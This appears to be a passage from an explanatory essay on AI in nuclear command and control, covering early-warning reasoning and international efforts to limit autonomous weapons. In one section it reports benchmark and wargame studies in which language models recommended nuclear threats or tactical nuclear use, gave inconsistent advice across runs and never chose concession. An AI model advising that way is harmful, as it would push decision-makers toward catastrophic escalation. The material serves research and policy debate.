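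The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a severe crisis put the chance at 1 in 1,000 for that day, a single alarm from the original system implies a 99 per cent chance of a real attack. The equipment is the same, but the leaders' opinion of the enemy has changed. Petrov made this sort of judgement when he reasoned about the five missiles. A person can use such knowledge in the decision, but a frightened or badly informed person can start with the wrong opinion, and one alarm will then seem to confirm it.

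All these checks take time. Rautenbach would therefore move away from launch on warning, or make land-based missiles slower to fire, so that leaders have longer to examine an AI system's output. Giving them more time seems more useful than adding a person to a process that allows only four minutes.

### Language models as advisers

The person in the loop may also read assessments written by a language model. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models answer questions about nuclear policy. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how threatening the situation sounded. They asked every version five times, shuffled the multiple-choice options, and collected about 380,000 answers in total.

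In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent of answers. The average rate was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Real differences in strategy may explain some of that gap.

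The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for a human supervisor. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An adviser who asked once would see a single answer with a plausible rationale, and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

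Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn both sides chose a move without seeing the other's, and could announce one thing and do another. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents escalated its already extreme moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

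Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the story, but the result is worrying for anyone who wants a model's help because time is short.

Payne's figures look far more alarming than those of Jensen and colleagues, but the two are not comparable. Payne counted games, each with many chances to escalate and a winner at the end, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers to single questions. The results also apply only to the model versions tested, and companies have since released newer ones. Neither experiment included human players or a person who could accept or reject the model's advice, so neither can show how a real commander would behave with or without such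 a model. Lamparth and colleagues, whom both papers cite, did compare models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, although that game had no nuclear options.

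## Whether states can agree on limits

FLI's notes do not list the policy measures that Docker and Boulanin discussed at the end of the interview, but Boulanin and colleagues had ended their 2020 study with four steps, which states could take in order or all at once:

- Raise awareness, so that officials, companies and researchers share a vocabulary and a realistic picture of the danger.
- Increase transparency about what each state is doing with military AI.
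- Work together on shared problems, such as how to test whether a machine-learning system is safe.
- Discuss, and if possible agree on, concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

The early steps would require little of anyone. Academics would talk first, because they can discuss general problems without giving away secrets. Officials would join them later, and formal negotiations would come last. To be more transparent, a state could publish its military AI strategy or appoint a single contact for the subject, since foreign officials often can't tell which ministry to call. It could also give the kind of warning missing from the Murmansk scenario, telling other states about harmless activities that might look threatening, such as exploring the seabed.

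Boulanin and colleagues wanted every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, as only China and India had done. They also wanted Russia and the United States to take their weapons off high alert. These two older measures would probably reduce the risk more than the plan's first steps, but Boulanin and colleagues considered both unrealistic in the politics of 2020, and some Russian and American workshop participants disagreed about the first. The plan therefore starts with what governments might accept.

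### A ban on fully automated launch

Workshop participants largely agreed that states could not limit military AI the way earlier treaties limited missiles, because the technology has too many uses and changes too fast. Most also thought it too early for a new agreement. But all of them were uncomfortable with using AI to fully automate nuclear command and control, which they thought was morally wrong and likely to cause accidental or inadvertent escalation. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that it was "not impossible to imagine" states prohibiting such systems in international law.

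The ban would be narrow by design, so states could keep the other uses of AI that they value. If Perimetr works as Hoffman described it, with an officer in a bunker making the final decision, the ban might not cover it. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is a harder case, because a defender could argue that the president had made the decision in advance. A treaty would need to specify how far in advance a human may make the decision to launch.

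Verification would be the main problem. Nobody can see from outside whether a command system has an automatic mode, so inspectors would have to read its code. Boulanin and colleagues thought it unlikely that any nuclear-armed state would allow this. A rival who could read the code might also learn how to break into the system. Even if a state allowed an inspection, engineers could change the software the next day.

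They therefore suggested that such an agreement might not need verification, like the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification protocol. That precedent is not altogether encouraging, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. A ban on automated launch might fare better, since automating the launch decision endangers a government as well as its enemies, and most governments would have little reason to cheat. The states most likely to cheat are those that fear a first strike would kill their leaders, and their compliance matters most.

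Limits on how states use AI might be easier to check than limits on what they build. Boulanin and colleagues suggested that states could keep autonomous surveillance drones out of certain areas or limit how long the drones operate there. A navy might notice a drone in a prohibited area.

### Binding law or voluntary rules

Boulanin and colleagues preferred small steps because they saw drawbacks in both international law and national rules. International law carries the most authority, but states may take decades to negotiate it and then settle for whatever the least willing of them will accept. A government can quickly adopt its own rules, but it can also quickly drop them, and others may not follow. They saw confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information, as a workable compromise because states can agree on them more easily than on a treaty and can still arrange to verify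 them.

Both alternatives have strong supporters, though they have argued mainly about autonomous weapons rather than nuclear ones. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of groups campaigning for a treaty, rejects the idea that states need more preparation. Before a conference in November 2026, it argued that governments already had a text to negotiate from and that over 70 had said they were ready to start. The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armed forces were already using such technology in battle and that delay put civilians at risk, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

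The United States took the other side in a paper for the same conference, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). American officials wanted a non-binding document, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. They also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

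The point about revision applies well to technical standards, which go out of date. It applies much less well to a rule that a human must authorise any nuclear launch, since better software would give no obvious reason to revise the rule. The campaigners can say what states should negotiate, but they have more trouble explaining why the states with the most advanced weapons would sign an agreement.

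### Pledges on nuclear launch

Before Boulanin spoke to Docker, the United States, Britain and France had told a 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". That year's US Nuclear Posture Review used similar wording and promised a human "in the loop" in all cases. Both texts appear in a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Boulanin commented on drafts of the report but is not an author.

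Read literally, the word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, so a state would break it by automating every step before the president's decision. The understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 brought in China but was narrower. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves each side free to automate the steps before it.

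Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position by October 2025 on keeping a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical", because specialists had not fully studied the technology. His statement is reassuring about the present, but it doesn't commit Russia to keeping a human in the decision in future.

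President Trump and Xi returned to the subject in November 2026. According to a Voice of America report that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken at face value, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear decisions. But no written statement released after the talks included it, so neither government has wording to hold the other to.

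Some governments without nuclear weapons object to these pledges altogether. The United States wanted its 2023 Political Declaration on responsible military AI to include a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but left it out when it sought other states' support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had worried in private that the principle might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. This worry is reasonable for a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons, but the pledge lost a chance to gain wider support because of it.

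### What "human control" leaves open

No nuclear-armed state has fully explained which actions must remain in human hands. Some may mean a human in the loop, and others only that a person watches and can intervene (often called a human on the loop). Su and colleagues found that even the term "nuclear command, control and communications" varies in meaning. In China it refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making, so two governments could sign the same text and exempt different equipment.

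The United States also applies different standards to different weapons. For autonomous weapons in general, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials largely avoid the word "control", partly because nobody can steer most weapons continuously from launch to impact. Russia considers it inappropriate for states to discuss forms and degrees of human involvement at all.

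Su and colleagues propose that governments go through the nuclear functions one by one and discuss what AI might do wrong in each. Some of the relevant information is already public. India, for example, has disclosed that only a political council can authorise nuclear use and that an executive council advises it. An agreement could specify which of these stages software may assist.

They also proposed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might need to include any platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, since a state could otherwise evade it by calling a nuclear drone conventional. They thought no autonomous nuclear weapon system was yet in operation, and it is usually easiest to ban something before it is in use. Russia's Poseidon drone would make a ban difficult, though, because it is presumably the kind of system the ban would cover.

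Rules about behaviour have a better record between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on procedures to prevent incidents at sea in 1972 and dangerous military activities in 1989. Su and colleagues suggested similar rules for military AI systems, and hotlines for incidents involving them. Such measures would address the ambiguity behind inadvertent escalation without requiring either side to show the other its software.

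Su and colleagues thought a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons was unrealistic because the nuclear-armed states trust one another so little. They saw more promise in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where states with and without nuclear weapons can try out ideas. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, two months after the interview. Pakistan, which has said little officially about AI and nuclear weapons, signed on to the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit in Seoul. In 2026 Boulanin took part in a panel on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The summits have produced only voluntary commitments.

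### The talks on autonomous weapons

States' longest-running effort to write rules for autonomous weapons has been under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members. The convention, adopted in 1980, is a framework with five protocols that contain the rules on particular kinds of weapon. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

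The talks began with informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the members set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a fundamental obstacle was the difficulty of identifying which technical features were the problem. States had been talking for eight years when Boulanin spoke to Docker. Almost a year later, in November 2023, they asked the experts to draft the elements of an agreement but left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. The mandate appears in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

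Boulanin had already written a good deal about what the rules might contain. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which he wrote with three co-authors in collaboration with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes three ways to keep control of an autonomous weapon. Users can restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its targets and where and how long it operates. They can control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians away. Or they can supervise it and intervene when necessary. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Marta Bo and Laura Bruun and published two months before the interview, examines how courts and governments could hold people responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon violates the laws of war. That is hard unless states first spell out what they expect of the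 people who develop and use the weapon.

Progress after the 2023 mandate was uneven. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate. The CCW's annual meeting that year skipped its general debate and finished in 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded. The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under it, states should do the following:

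- keep the weapons under responsible human command
- limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation
- be able to switch the weapons off where feasible
- guard against automation bias
- accept that responsibility cannot pass to a machine

This is close to what Boulanin and his co-authors had proposed, although many governments and the ICRC had pushed for similar things.

The ICRC objected that the experts had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to prohibit. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support, but the experts left it out of the final text.

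The definition is also not fully settled. The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, and so cause death, without intervention by an operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The lawyer Aurel Sari argued in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording might cover almost any sensor on a military network that could help find a target. The chair of the talks maintained that the meaning had not changed.

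### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a protocol within a year, as Magnus Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, which Løvold covered in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States wanted an even slower process that would not end in binding rules.

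| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Document with its legal force left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

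The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final document, the experts will write the instrument itself and recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The document also records that the conference failed to adopt its agenda or rules of procedure.

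This is an advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. It also fits what Boulanin and colleagues had predicted about negotiated law, since after 12 years of talks states had agreed to write an instrument without deciding what kind. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

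The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so its decisions don't show how lopsided opinion among states is. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, voted 163 to 5 to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained.

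The majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only on restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Japan argued in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if the states with advanced technology took part. A treaty without those states could still create political pressure, but it would not legally bind the armed forces most likely to use such weapons on a large scale.

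The experts meet again on 1 March 2027. Their recommendation on legal force will also need consensus, so the United States, Russia or Israel, acting alone, could block a binding protocol.
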